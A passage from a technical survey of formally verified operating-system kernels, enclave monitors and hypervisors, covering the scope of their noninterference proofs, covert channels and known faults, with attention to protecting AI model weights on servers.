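Ferraiuolo and colleagues call the restriction to one core the biggest remaining limitation. They suggest putting a single lock around the monitor so that only one core can use it at a time and the existing style of proof would still apply.

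Of Komodo's assumptions, the one about devices fits a weight server worst. seL4's proof requires trust in every device that uses DMA, whereas Komodo relies on hardware to keep devices away from secure memory. That would protect the weights in an enclave from a compromised network card, but it would also block the GPU, which has to read them. Komodo has no support for devices, so an enclave could pass weights to a GPU only through ordinary memory, where the operating system can read them. Encrypting the weights would help only if the GPU could decrypt them itself and keep the operating system out of the GPU's memory.

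### What became of it

The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, a hobbyist computer. Its processor includes TrustZone, but the machine cannot isolate secure memory or perform hardware-backed attestation. Komodo's developers wrote that the prototype "unfortunately offers no practical security", though they expected the proof to carry over unchanged to a suitable Arm machine. As a test, they ran a notary program that assigns an order to documents and signs them. The program needed 145 kilobytes of memory.

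Komodo is no longer maintained, according to a notice in *Project Komodo*, the public Microsoft repository that holds its code and proofs. Microsoft archived the repository on 16 November 2023.

SGX has outlasted Komodo. Intel has dropped SGX from its desktop processors but still supports it on servers, where Schulze and colleagues say it remains a popular choice. Their own system, CCX, is close to what Komodo's developers had in mind. It reproduces SGX's instructions in about 4,400 lines of Arm firmware and runs existing SGX programs after recompilation. It isolates memory using Arm's newer confidential computing hardware, which is designed mainly to protect whole virtual machines. However, CCX has no proof, and its threat model assumes that the monitor contains no vulnerabilities.

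Experience with another unverified monitor suggests that this is a lot to assume. Nelson et al. (2019) examined Keystone, an open-source enclave monitor for RISC-V processors that was still under development. They found a buffer overflow in it, and a design flaw that let an enclave create enclaves inside itself. Keystone's developers fixed both.

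## How far can automatic provers check confidentiality without hand-written proofs?

Komodo's developers left much of the detailed reasoning to an SMT solver, but they had to guide it with annotations in the code, such as the conditions that hold before and after each procedure. Three projects at the University of Washington avoided such annotations by using what they call push-button verification. Developers write a specification and the code, and a solver either proves that the two agree or returns a case in which they don't. The developers still have to state which facts about the kernel's data always hold, but not prove them. For one small kernel, the solver took 72 minutes to prove noninterference. But the method works only on interfaces designed to suit the solver, and the three projects covered only single-core systems.

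### One system call in Hyperkernel

Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, verified a kernel based on xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. It has 50 handlers for system calls, exceptions and interrupts. For each one, the verifier follows every path through the compiled code, using unknowns in place of actual values. (It reads LLVM's intermediate code, a form between C and machine code.) This produces a formula for the new state in terms of the old state and the call's arguments. The specification, written in Python, produces another formula. The verifier then asks the solver Z3 for a counterexample to this statement:

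if s ∼ c, then spec(s, x) ∼ code(c, x)

Here s is a state of the specification, c is a state of the code and x stands for the arguments. s ∼ c means that the two states correspond and that the kernel's data in c are consistent. If Z3 shows that no counterexample exists, the statement is proved. Otherwise the developer gets a concrete state and arguments that trigger the bug.

The verifier can follow every path only if every path ends. It writes out each iteration of a loop, so it can easily handle a loop of four iterations. But if the number of iterations depends on the size of a table, the formula grows with the table and soon becomes too large for the solver. Hyperkernel therefore has a finite interface, in which every call ends within a small, fixed number of steps, however large the kernel's tables are.

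The system call dup shows what this requires. Unix programs refer to open files by small numbers called file descriptors, and dup creates a second descriptor for the same file. Under the Unix standard, dup(old) must choose the lowest unused number, so the kernel has to search the descriptor table. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the new number by calling dup(old, new). The kernel only has to check that both numbers are in range, that old refers to an open file and that new is unused. It then copies the entry and adds one to the file's reference count. The number of steps is small and does not depend on the size of the table.

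If the programmer forgot to increase the count, Z3 might return a state in which process 32 is running and its descriptor 1 refers to file 1, together with the call dup(1, 0). After this call, the count is 2 in the specification but still 1 in the code.

Other calls changed in the same way. Programs choose which page of memory to allocate, and they free pages one at a time. Unprivileged libraries do the searching and looping, so a bug in that code harms only the process that contains it. Verifying all of Hyperkernel took about 15 minutes on eight cores. A member of the seL4 team, who as a reviewer guided the paper to publication, told the seL4 mailing list in 2018 that the automation was impressive but that Hyperkernel, unlike seL4, was a toy.

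### What memory isolation leaves open

Nelson and colleagues also proved that any page a process can write to belongs to that process alone and contains ordinary data, not page tables. They proved a similar property for pages a process can read. Hyperkernel, unlike any verified seL4 configuration, has system calls for managing the IOMMU, and the team proved isolation properties for those too. One of these proofs failed at first because the kernel could reclaim pages of an IOMMU table that a device was still using. The specification had the same fault as the code, so comparing the two would not have exposed it.

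These properties fall short of noninterference because they describe only which memory a process can access, not what it can learn from the results of system calls. For example, a process names the page it wants to allocate, and the call fails if another process already has that page. A process that holds a secret can take page 7 to signal a 1 or leave it free to signal a 0, and another process can read the bit by trying to allocate page 7. Neither process accesses the other's memory, so the isolation property still holds. Hyperkernel even lets processes read its list of free pages to help them choose one.

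### Noninterference as a question for a solver

In *Nickel* (2018), Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that Hyperkernel's proof did not exclude covert channels through system calls, and extended the method to noninterference. A developer gives Nickel a policy consisting of a set of domains, the relation ⇝, and a function dom(a, s) that assigns action a to a domain when the system is in state s. In a kernel that isolates processes, for example, dom returns the running process for most calls and the scheduler for a call that switches processes. The policy for one such kernel takes 14 lines of Python, which people have to check themselves because the proof takes the policy as given.

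Nickel adapts Rushby's definition of intransitive noninterference so that dom, the function that assigns each action to a domain, can depend on the state. Deleting an action can change which process is running, and therefore which domain performs the later actions. So the definition requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the actions not permitted to affect it is deleted.

Nickel sends Z3 the unwinding conditions for single actions. They are output consistency, step consistency and local respect, as before, with four additions:

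- An invariant holds in the initial state, and every action preserves it. It stands in for "a state the system can reach", which the solver's logic cannot express. The other conditions need to hold only in states that satisfy the invariant.
- "Looks the same to u" is an equivalence relation.
- If s and t look the same to dom(a, s), then dom(a, s) = dom(a, t).
- If s and t look the same to u, then dom(a, s) ⇝ u exactly when dom(a, t) ⇝ u.

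The last two conditions prevent the choice of acting domain from depending on data that the domains concerned cannot see. The researchers wrote two general proofs by hand in the proof assistant Coq, and neither needs repeating for a new kernel. One shows that these conditions imply noninterference for any system. The other shows that noninterference carries over from a specification to code that meets a further set of conditions.

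The proof must then extend from the interface specification to the code, but an ordinary refinement can lose secrecy. Nickel avoids this by requiring the specification and the code to be deterministic and to have the same actions. Z3 checks that the initial states correspond, that each action takes corresponding states to corresponding states, and that both versions return the same output. Both must also assign each action to the same domain. Nickel defines noninterference as an equation between outputs, so it also holds for the code if the code always gives the same outputs as the specification.

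The drawback is that a call must not return an arbitrary free page. The designer must specify the allocation algorithm, let the caller choose the page, or hide physical page numbers from programs.

When a condition fails, Nickel reports the condition, the call, its arguments and the states involved. Suppose information must not flow from process A to process B, and a call returns the error "not found" for a free page but "access denied" for a page that belongs to another process. A counterexample would be B making this call with argument 7 in two states that look the same to B, one where page 7 is free and one where it belongs to A. B gets different error codes, so output consistency fails. The developer then has to decide whether the interface leaks or whether they described B's view wrongly.

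### The leaks that interface designs contain

If an interface's design leaks information, no implementation of it can be secure. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues collected known examples of such leaks from earlier systems and added each kind to their own kernel's specification as a test. Nickel found a counterexample every time. The table shows some of these leaks, and one from an earlier kernel, HiStar.

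| Channel | How a process sends a bit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Creates a process or doesn't, which changes the next process's number | Separate ranges of numbers for each domain |
| Resource exhaustion | Takes the last free page or leaves it | Quotas |
| Error codes | Takes a page or leaves it, which changes the error another process gets | Check permissions before anything else |
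| Scheduling | Starts many processes, so that others run less often | A fixed schedule, or time slices that processes need permission to assign |
| Deletion | Deletes or keeps an object that another process can read | Require permission to write to the object itself |

Their main system, NiStar, is a kernel for x86-64 processors whose 46 operations take 3,155 lines of code to implement. It attaches labels to every object. If we ignore the integrity labels, each object has a set S of secrecy tags and a set O of tags that it owns, and information may flow from object 1 to object 2 if each tag in S₁ is also in O₁, S₂ or O₂.

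This rule can express a weight server's policy with a single tag, w. The Weights domain has w as a secrecy tag, the Gate owns w, and the Network has no tags. Information may flow from the Weights domain to the Gate, because the Gate owns w, and from the Gate to the Network, because the Gate has no secrecy tags. It may not flow directly from the Weights domain to the Network, because the Network neither has w as a secrecy tag nor owns it. Requests may still flow inwards. Nobody has built such a server on NiStar, but NiStar's noninterference proof covers policies of this form.

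Such leaks through the scheduler have measurable effects. In one experiment, a process recorded how many time slices passed between its turns while another process repeatedly created and killed 30 child processes. The gaps rose and fell with the other process's activity under an ordinary round-robin scheduler, which gives each process a turn in order, but stayed constant under NiStar's verified scheduler. This result covers only time counted in slices, because Nickel does not model physical time.

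NiKOS, the second system, copies the interface of the CertiKOS kernel and has seven operations. Building it exposed a mismatch between the CertiKOS specification and code for starting a process. The specification treated loading the program file as having no effect, but the code used up memory quota. NiKOS instead starts each process empty and loads each page when the process first needs it.

For ARINC 653, the standard for avionics operating systems, the researchers checked only a specification of its 14 communication operations, which they wrote from the standard's pseudocode. Nickel reproduced all three leaks that Zhao and colleagues had found. One came from missing permission checks, another from identifiers that partitions shared, and the third from error codes. After the researchers fixed these leaks, the verification succeeded.

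A successful check can still miss a leak if the policy gives one domain too much power. The policy for ARINC 653 routes all messages through a single "transmitter" domain, so, as Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues point out, checking against it cannot reveal a fault that mixes data from different ports. They recommend splitting the transmitter into smaller domains. NiKOS had a similar weakness, because its policy let information flow from any process to the scheduler and from there to any other process. A second version removed the flows to the scheduler.

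A weight server's release gate has the same problem. If one gate handles every customer, the policy allows it to pass one customer's conversation to another. A separate gate for each connection would let the solver detect such a leak.

### Turning an interpreter into a verifier

Hyperkernel's verifier could not handle assembly code, so the code that saves registers and switches between processes remained unverified. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with Serval, a framework that makes it easier to build verifiers for machine code. The developer writes an interpreter, an ordinary program that reads instructions one by one and carries them out. The interpreter is written in Rosette, a language that can run it on unknown values as well as known ones.

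One example is a six-instruction program that replaces the number in a register with its sign. Given 42, the interpreter returns 1. Given an unknown X, it returns a formula that equals −1 if X < 0, 1 if X > 0, and 0 otherwise. That formula describes every possible run, so a solver can compare it with a specification.

When the program branches on whether X is negative, the next instruction is number 4 if it is and number 2 if it isn't. If the interpreter keeps "4 or 2" as a single value, it has to consider every instruction in the program at each later step and may never finish. Serval avoids this by splitting the run at the branch and following each case separately. Without this and similar optimisations, the proofs that the two larger test systems' code follows its specification did not finish within two hours.

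Those systems were versions of CertiKOS and Komodo for a 64-bit RISC-V processor. Serval checks the final binary, including assembly and start-up code, so developers don't have to trust the compiler, or the assembler and linker that both original proofs relied on.

The team could not repeat the original security theorems. One step of the CertiKOS theorem can include any number of actions by other processes before control returns, and Serval's logic cannot express a step of unlimited length. For CertiKOS, the team instead proved Nickel's conditions and the three properties of single actions from which the CertiKOS developers had derived their theorem. For Komodo, they proved only Nickel's conditions, on a version that lacked attestation and did not let enclaves add memory while running.

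Nickel's conditions exposed another leak in CertiKOS. CertiKOS numbers each process's children consecutively from a range belonging to that process, so a third child's number reveals that its parent had already created two others. The original theorem allowed this because it did not restrict what a parent reveals to a new child. In the new version, the parent chooses the child's number.

The Komodo theorems are harder to compare, because Nelson and colleagues found a fault that only the new specification excludes but say there may also be faults that only the original excludes. In their later survey, they note that conditions on single actions are easier to understand than statements about whole runs, though readers then have to trust the chosen views, as with nonleakage.

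The table compares the systems. All the times are from the same model of processor, but Hyperkernel's is for eight cores and those for the three Nickel systems are for four.

| System | What the solver proved | Code it checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperkernel | Correctness and memory isolation | LLVM code | About 15 minutes |
| NiStar | Noninterference with labels | LLVM code | 72 minutes |
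| NiKOS | Noninterference between processes | LLVM code | 7 seconds |
| ARINC 653 | Noninterference between partitions | None, interface only | 8 seconds |
| CertiKOS on RISC-V | Correctness and noninterference conditions | Binary | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Komodo on RISC-V | Correctness and noninterference conditions | Binary | About 13 minutes |

Work on Serval also uncovered 18 bugs in existing software, all of which the developers fixed. Fifteen were in the Linux kernel's compilers for BPF, a language for small programs that users can load into the kernel. The compilers produced wrong machine instructions in corner cases that Linux's large test suite had missed. The other three were in Keystone. The solver found Keystone's buffer overflow and an invalid bit shift, but the researchers found the flaw that allowed enclaves inside enclaves by comparing their specification with the code by hand.

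The work also uncovered a fault in the RISC-V processor, which ignored the setting that restricts access to its performance counters. Any program could therefore read the counters and learn something about what other programs had done. To prevent this, the ported monitors save and restore the counters at every switch. No proof about the software would have revealed the fault, because such a proof assumes that the processor behaves as modelled.

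### The limits

In Nelson, in *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*, the price of automation is a loss of generality, along with the need for custom tools and careful system design. These are the main restrictions as of 2019:

- **Bounded code.** Every handler must finish within a fixed number of steps. Some of seL4's operations, such as revoking capabilities, do not.
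- **One core.** Each handler runs from start to finish with interrupts off, and no other core runs at the same time.
- **Trusted tools.** A bug in Z3 or in the verifier could let a false statement pass. Nelson and colleagues checked Hyperkernel with a version of Z3 from each month since January 2016, and none found a counterexample. This is only modest evidence, since the versions share most of their code.
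- **Start-up.** Hyperkernel and the Nickel systems rely on unverified start-up code. The RISC-V ports verify theirs, from the state in which the hardware or bootloader hands over control.
- **Hardware.** The processor must match the model. Hyperkernel relies on the IOMMU to keep DMA in a separate region of memory, whereas the RISC-V ports exclude DMA attacks because the architecture had no IOMMU at the time.
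- **Timing.** None of the proofs cover physical time or caches.

### What would fit on a weight server

Nobody has verified a weight server in this way, but these examples suggest which parts would suit the method. Setting one entry in an IOMMU table takes a fixed number of steps, and Hyperkernel already has verified calls for this. Passing a fixed-size message between domains would also be suitable.

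An automatic prover could handle wiping the weights from main memory if each kernel call cleared one page. A terabyte of weights fills about 244 million 4-kilobyte pages, too many for a single call to clear. A library outside the kernel could make these calls in a loop, and the kernel would only have to refuse to reassign a page that still contained weights.

The release gate could also be simple enough for an automatic prover. A call might accept one token, check that its number is in the vocabulary, check that the domain has allowance left, subtract one from the allowance, and place the token in the Network's buffer. A solver could prove that nothing else gets through and that the allowance is never exceeded. The limit would apply per timer tick, since the models have no clock.

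Other parts don't fit because they contain loops whose length depends on their input. These include the programs that read model files, split text into tokens, handle network connections and schedule requests, as well as a GPU driver that processes queues of commands. On a kernel like NiStar, they could run unverified outside the kernel, with the tag w on everything that handles weights. The kernel would then block their direct routes to the Network, provided that the IOMMU also confined the GPU. But the kernel would have to run on a single core, which is a severe restriction for a machine that feeds several GPUs.

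## Do the proofs reach multicore hypervisors and confidential virtual machines?

Proofs exist for both multicore hypervisors and confidential virtual machines, but none yet covers everything a GPU server would need. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University proved confidentiality for SeKVM, a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor for multicore Arm processors. Its verified code also controls the IOMMU. A year later, they and Arm published a proof for firmware that protects virtual machines from the hypervisor. Amazon now runs a partly verified hypervisor in its commercial cloud, but the proof still doesn't cover the code that manages PCI devices, which include GPUs.

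### The trouble with several cores

A single-core kernel can turn interrupts off and finish a call before any other software runs. On several cores, other software keeps running during the call, and the cores' steps can interleave. If two cores take ten steps each, those steps can interleave in 184,756 different orders.

Locks help because only one core at a time can hold a lock and change the data it protects. But locks restrict only the hypervisor's code. For each virtual machine, the hypervisor keeps a page table that records the physical page behind each address the machine uses. The processor's translation hardware reads that table without taking any lock.

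Li and colleagues show how this can leak a secret. Suppose the hypervisor should give virtual machine A page 7, which is free, while page 8 contains virtual machine B's secrets. A faulty function enters page 8 in A's table and then corrects it to page 7, holding the lock the whole time.

| Moment | Entry in A's page table | What A can read from another core |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | None | Nothing |
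| After the first write | Page 8 | B's secrets |
| After the second write | Page 7 | Its own new page |

The final entry is correct, so this function would pass a refinement proof that compares only the states before and after the call. According to Li and colleagues, it would also pass under the CertiKOS method, because that method's model leaves out the translation hardware's reads.

Processors also reorder memory accesses to save time. An Arm core may carry out two writes in the opposite order from the program, as long as that core's own program gets the same results, but a program on another core may see the writes out of order. Proofs usually assume sequential consistency, where all accesses happen in a single order that respects the order in each program. Before such a proof applies to an Arm chip, someone has to show that reordering makes no difference.

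### Splitting KVM in two

KVM and the Linux kernel it belongs to have more than two million lines of code. Li and colleagues moved the parts that enforce isolation into a small core called KCore so that they wouldn't have to verify all of it. KCore has 3,800 lines of C and assembly plus a cryptographic library. Everything else, including the host's Linux kernel, became KServ, which runs with fewer privileges. The proof treats KServ as an attacker, much as Komodo treats the operating system.

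KServ still schedules the virtual machines, chooses their memory and emulates devices for them. When a virtual machine uses an address that has no page yet:

1. The processor passes control to KCore, which saves the machine's registers in its own private memory.
2. KCore switches to KServ, which proposes a page.
3. KCore checks that the page is free and that no device assigned to KServ or another virtual machine can reach it.
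4. KCore removes the page from KServ's page table and adds it to the virtual machine's.

When a virtual machine releases a page, KCore fills it with zeros before KServ can reuse it. If a server holding model weights ran inside such a virtual machine, the host's Linux kernel could not read the weights in main memory or find them in a recycled page.

The attacker may control KServ, other virtual machines and devices that use DMA. Side channels and flaws inside the protected virtual machine are out of scope. Li and colleagues trust the compiler, the proof assistant Coq and their model of the machine. They proved the C code and the assembly code correct separately but did not join the two proofs, because that would require a verified compiler for multicore Arm code and none existed.

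### From interleaved steps to single steps

The proof has 34 layers, each with a specification simpler than the code beneath it. It covers one core at a time and treats the others as a source of unknown events, such as writes to a shared table. It assumes that these events follow certain rules, such as rules about locks, but assumes nothing about their timing, so the result holds for every interleaving.

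The proof then has to show that a locked section of code can count as a single step. Other cores can't write to the protected data during that section, so only their reads matter. For each shared table, the researchers define what a reader on another core can observe and list those observations in order. A correct version of the page-table function produces two observations, first no entry and then page 7. Every read gives the result from either before or after the update, so the update can count as one step.

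The faulty function produces a third observation, page 8, which is not in the specification. Li and colleagues require the specification to include everything the code lets other cores observe, so the faulty function fails. Their layers therefore simplify the code without hiding leaks.

### What the theorem says about a virtual machine's data

The domains are KServ and the virtual machines. Let view(p, s) be the private data of domain p in state s, which includes its registers and the memory it owns. The theorem compares two runs, from one moment when p is about to act to the next such moment, whatever the others do in between. It rests on four conditions for states s and t:

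- If p acts and view(p, s) = view(p, t), its views are still equal afterwards.
- If another domain acts and p remains inactive, p's view doesn't change.
- If another domain acts and p becomes active as a result, equal views remain equal.
- Events on other cores also keep equal views equal.

For confidentiality, p is the adversary, which can be KServ or another virtual machine. For integrity, p is the virtual machine under protection.

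Ordinary virtual machines would routinely violate this theorem, because they send data through devices that KServ manages. For example, a virtual machine might encrypt a secret and share the encrypted page with KServ so that KServ can send it over the network. Different secrets produce different encrypted pages, and KServ can detect the difference even though it can't decrypt them.

Li and colleagues handle this with data oracles. When KServ reads released data, the proof replaces the real value with the next number from an arbitrary sequence that depends only on KServ's own state. KServ then gets the same number in both runs. The proof must hold for every possible sequence, so it covers any value KServ might read.

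Data oracles cover three kinds of information that a virtual machine releases: pages it shares explicitly, register values it passes to emulated devices, and requests to turn its virtual processors on or off. The proof does not check that the shared pages are encrypted. Li and colleagues assume that virtual machines encrypt their own traffic and never reveal private data, even by accident.

A weight server inside SeKVM would send its answers through such pages, so its release gate would still need its own proof.

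### Control of the IOMMU

seL4's proof assumes that devices either don't use DMA or behave properly. SeKVM's proof covers hostile devices, because KCore has full control of the IOMMU (called the SMMU on Arm). KServ contains the IOMMU's driver, but it can't reach the IOMMU directly. Each attempt passes control to KCore, which checks the request.

KCore also manages the tables that define which memory each device can access. If a virtual machine has its own device, that device's table can't change after the machine boots. Two of the five bugs that Li and colleagues describe from the noninterference proofs involved devices' access to memory. In one, KCore lost track of a page's owner when several of KServ's devices used the same page, so a device could access memory that already belonged to a virtual machine. In the other, KServ could change a device's table after the virtual machine had booted.

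On a weight server, this would keep a compromised network card under KServ's control from reading the weights in the virtual machine's memory. A GPU assigned to that machine could access the machine's memory but not KServ's or another virtual machine's. However, an IOMMU controls only access to main memory, so it does not protect the weights in the GPU's own memory.

### Measured performance

The researchers compared SeKVM with ordinary KVM from Linux 4.18 on an eight-core Arm server with 16 gigabytes of memory. A call from a virtual machine to the hypervisor and back took 3,720 processor cycles on SeKVM and 2,896 on KVM. Across four such basic operations, SeKVM was 17% to 28% slower.

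Real applications spend most of their time on other work, and in most tests SeKVM was less than 10% slower than the same machine without a hypervisor. It did worst at sending bulk data over the network, because the virtual machine has to call KCore to share each packet. A weight server's answers are mostly short texts, so this slowdown should matter less there, but nobody has measured it.

The tests also showed that many applications ran more than four times slower than on full SeKVM when limited to a single virtual processor and run without two other optimisations.

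### Reordered memory accesses

The 2021 proof assumes sequential consistency. Li and colleagues argued that this was safe because KCore's locks contain barriers, instructions that keep memory accesses in order. But the translation hardware reads page tables without using the locks. A follow-up method called VRM deals with this. Instead of redoing the whole proof for reordered memory, it shows that a program behaves the same with and without reordering if it meets six conditions. One is that the code has no data races, which occur when one core changes data while another core accesses it without a common lock. The locks themselves and the translation hardware are exempt. Arm's firmware, which Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, verified, doesn't meet this condition, but their proof uses the other five:

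- The code has barriers wherever it needs them, above all in its locks.
- If a locked section changes several page-table entries, reordering those changes can't produce results that the sequential model excludes.
- After removing an entry, the code executes a barrier and then clears old translations from the processor.
- If cores share the hypervisor's or monitor's own page table, the code fills each entry only once.
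- The code's behaviour doesn't depend on how untrusted software uses its own memory.

Some of the firmware's code modifies shared data without a common lock, so the researchers had to prove a separate condition for that code. The firmware keeps a list of each virtual machine's virtual processors and a count of how many remain. To delete a virtual processor, it clears that processor's entry and then lowers the count. Another core can delete the virtual machine once the count is zero.

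On an Arm chip, the lower count could become visible to the other core first, and that core might then reuse a list that still contained an entry. The prototype firmware had this bug, which an ordinary test could easily miss because it depends on the exact timing of two cores. A barrier between the two writes fixed it.

### Arm's firmware for confidential virtual machines

The 2022 proof is for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which protects whole virtual machines, called Realms, from the hypervisor. As in Komodo's proposal, the hardware provides simple isolation and verified software provides the remaining protections. The processor checks each memory access, including DMA, against a table that assigns every 4-kilobyte block of memory to one of four worlds. Software in the normal world, where the hypervisor runs, can't access Realm memory. A monitor manages the Realms, and a second,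 more privileged piece of firmware changes the table.

The hypervisor still decides how much memory a Realm gets, and it can take memory back at any time without the Realm's permission. This breaks noninterference, because the hypervisor changes the Realm's private memory. The Realm's data stays secret, though, because the monitor fills the memory with zeros before returning it to the hypervisor. If the Realm later uses the missing address, the monitor stops it, so the Realm never reads altered data.

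Li and colleagues therefore compared the real system with an ideal one, in which every Realm has its own physically separate memory and registers. They proved that every read gives the same result in both systems. The hypervisor can't read a Realm's memory in the ideal system, so it can't learn that data in the real one either.

A Realm can release data only by writing to memory outside its protected range or by passing values in certain registers when it makes a call. The ideal system and these rules take up about 200 lines of Coq. A reviewer has to trust those lines but not the longer firmware specification, which makes the theorem easier to assess. As in SeKVM, the rules don't limit what a Realm writes to shared memory.

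The firmware has about 4,300 lines of C and assembly. The proof leaves out the cryptographic library for attestation and the assembly code that runs at start-up.

The hardest leaks to see were at the boundary between C and assembly. In one case, an assembly function set a register to zero and called a C function. The C function, as compiled, put a secret in that register and then called a second assembly function, which wrote the register to memory. Each function could pass its own proof, but together they stored the secret instead of zero.

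To catch such leaks, the researchers treat a register's value as unknown after a C function runs, unless Arm's rules for function calls determine it. Assembly code must not depend on an unknown value or return one to untrusted software. With this check, they found that the firmware did not clear some registers when it returned to the hypervisor, so parts of a Realm's state could leak. The CR2 leak in CertiKOS was the same kind of fault.

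No processor with the new hardware existed in 2022, so the researchers estimated performance on an older Arm machine that imitated the extra work but couldn't enforce the isolation. A call from a virtual machine to the hypervisor and back took 1,865 nanoseconds instead of 362. Most applications were less than 8% slower than on ordinary KVM, and the worst, the database MongoDB, was 18% slower.

The theorem applies to an early prototype of the firmware. VeriGu's public code repository, *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, contains the Coq proofs, so outsiders can check them. The threat model excludes physical attacks and leaves side channels to other defences. Realms also could not take direct control of a device, so a Realm could have passed plaintext weights to a GPU only through memory that the hypervisor can read. The researchers expected later hardware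 to allow direct control.

AMD and Intel sell similar protection for virtual machines under the names SEV and TDX. In 2022, Li and colleagues pointed out that the security of both depended on complex, unverified microcode and firmware. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs of confidentiality and integrity for AMD SEV, based on a formal model of confidential virtual machines. The value of these proofs for a weight server on AMD processors would depend on how closely that model matches AMD's actual firmware and hardware.

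### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Mulligan (2025) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component of the hypervisor in Amazon's cloud. According to InfoQ (2026), it was released commercially in June 2026. It runs on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own 192-core Arm processor.

The design resembles SeKVM's. A small program, the isolation engine, controls access to the virtual machines' memory and registers. It is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The rest of the hypervisor still creates and schedules virtual machines, but it must go through the isolation engine for any operation that touches their data.

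Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* outlines the 330,000-line proof, written in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant also used for seL4. The team first proved that the code follows its specification, always finishes and never fails with a runtime error. The specification says, for example, that if the engine receives a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already running, it must return the error "already on" and change nothing else.

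The team then connected this specification to a simpler one and proved a form of noninterference for the simpler one, with exceptions for information releases that the policy permits. The strength of the theorem depends on those exceptions, as it does for SeKVM.

The proof covers less than the first announcement suggested. In December 2025, Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues say they have verified the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of failed memory accesses. They have not yet verified the management of PCI devices or virtual interrupts. Servers normally connect GPUs through PCI, so the theorem does not yet cover the most important step in giving a virtual machine a GPU.

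The available account of concurrency is also incomplete. Mulligan reports that the team verified the engine's locks with two other tools, Iris and Verus, but Amazon Science says it will explain how the team reasons about concurrent code in future posts.

Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* says the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* says they also depend on a formal specification of the Graviton5 architecture.

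Amazon has released its general proof tools as open source, and *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes a white paper on the engine as open for public review. The engine's source code and proofs were not public at its commercial release, but Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect them. Until that happens, outsiders must trust Amazon that the theorem and the code match the description, whereas anyone can download the Arm proofs and run the checker.

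Wilson also presents the wider Nitro system as a way to run language models without exposing their weights to Amazon's staff. That claim rests on the system's design, attestation and restrictions on staff access. The isolation proof covers one component on Graviton5 machines.

### Neutrality's Atoll

Neutrality is building Atoll, a hosting platform based on seL4. Its *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) lists four threats that Atoll should withstand: a virtual machine that breaks out of its isolation, an attack by one virtual machine on another, compromised storage and compromised management software. In September 2025, the company planned a working demonstration by the end of that year and several industrial pilots in 2026.

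The seL4 Foundation describes Atoll as providing a mathematical proof of isolation between customers' workloads. No published theorem about Atoll is known, so this describes what Neutrality intends to deliver. The existing seL4 confidentiality proofs cover only one core and no IOMMU. A platform that runs many customers' virtual machines on a large server would need new proofs that cover multiple cores and an IOMMU, or a design that doesn't need those proofs.

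## Where have faults been found in verified systems?

Between July 2024 and July 2026, the seL4 project published fixes for seven security faults in its kernel, none of them in code that the proofs cover. Four were in unverified configurations, and three were in code that the proofs assume to be correct.

A verified system can still fail in three ways. The proof may be invalid, for example because of a bug in the program that checked it. One of its assumptions may be false. Or the theorem may cover less than readers think. None of seL4's seven faults came from an invalid proof. Three were in code that was wrongly assumed to be correct. The other four were in versions of seL4 that the proofs don't cover, which a reader could miss if told only that seL4 is verified.

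### seL4's fixes since 2024

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists three of the faults, and the notes for releases 14 and 16 list the other four. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists none. The Foundation assigned the severity ratings itself.

| Release | Fault | Where the faulty code lay | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (July 2024) | Crash when passing an interrupt to a virtual processor | Unverified configuration: multicore hypervisor on Arm | Critical |
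| 13 | Crash during cache maintenance | Unverified configuration: 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | Critical |
| 13 | Cleared memory could keep its old contents outside the cache | Assumed code: cache handling on Arm | Medium |
| 14 (November 2025) | Crash from wrong bookkeeping of virtual processors | Unverified configuration: x86 with VT-x | Critical |
| 16 (July 2026) | Crash during cache maintenance | Assumed code: cache handling on 32-bit Arm | Critical |
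| 16 | Escape from a virtual machine into the kernel | Unverified configuration: x86-64 with VT-x | Critical |
| 16 | One thread could overwrite another's register value | Assumed code: context switching on Arm | Medium |

Three of the four faults in unverified configurations involved virtual machines, either on x86 or on multicore Arm. A GPU server would probably need one of these configurations. The worst fault, the escape in release 16, let a malicious program that manages a virtual machine run its own code with the kernel's full privileges, with help from software inside that machine. On a weight server, that would expose everything in main memory. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform on seL4, brought the crash in release 14 to light. People who build products on the kernel evidently need parts of it that the proofs don't yet cover.

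The faults in assumed code are more awkward for the method, because at least two of them also affected verified configurations. The clearest case is the register fault, which had been in the 64-bit Arm version since release 9 and could make a guest operating system lose a register value to another thread that the kernel had switched in. The integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, which Proofcraft completed in 2025, limits what a running domain can change. For more than a year, a configuration with this proof also had an integrity fault. The proof was still valid because it assumes that the low-level code that saves and restores registers is correct.

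The memory fault in release 13 is the one most like a leak of weights. When the kernel cleared a page, some Arm chips could leave the zeros in the cache and the old contents in main memory, where a program that bypassed the cache could still read them. The seL4 Foundation thought an attack unlikely, because systems with strict isolation already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries. A server that reused memory holding weights across those boundaries would not have that protection.

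The seven faults also don't include a floating-point leak between domains, which release 14 fixed. The release notes list that fix among ordinary improvements rather than security fixes, so someone whose main concern is secrecy should read the whole list of changes.

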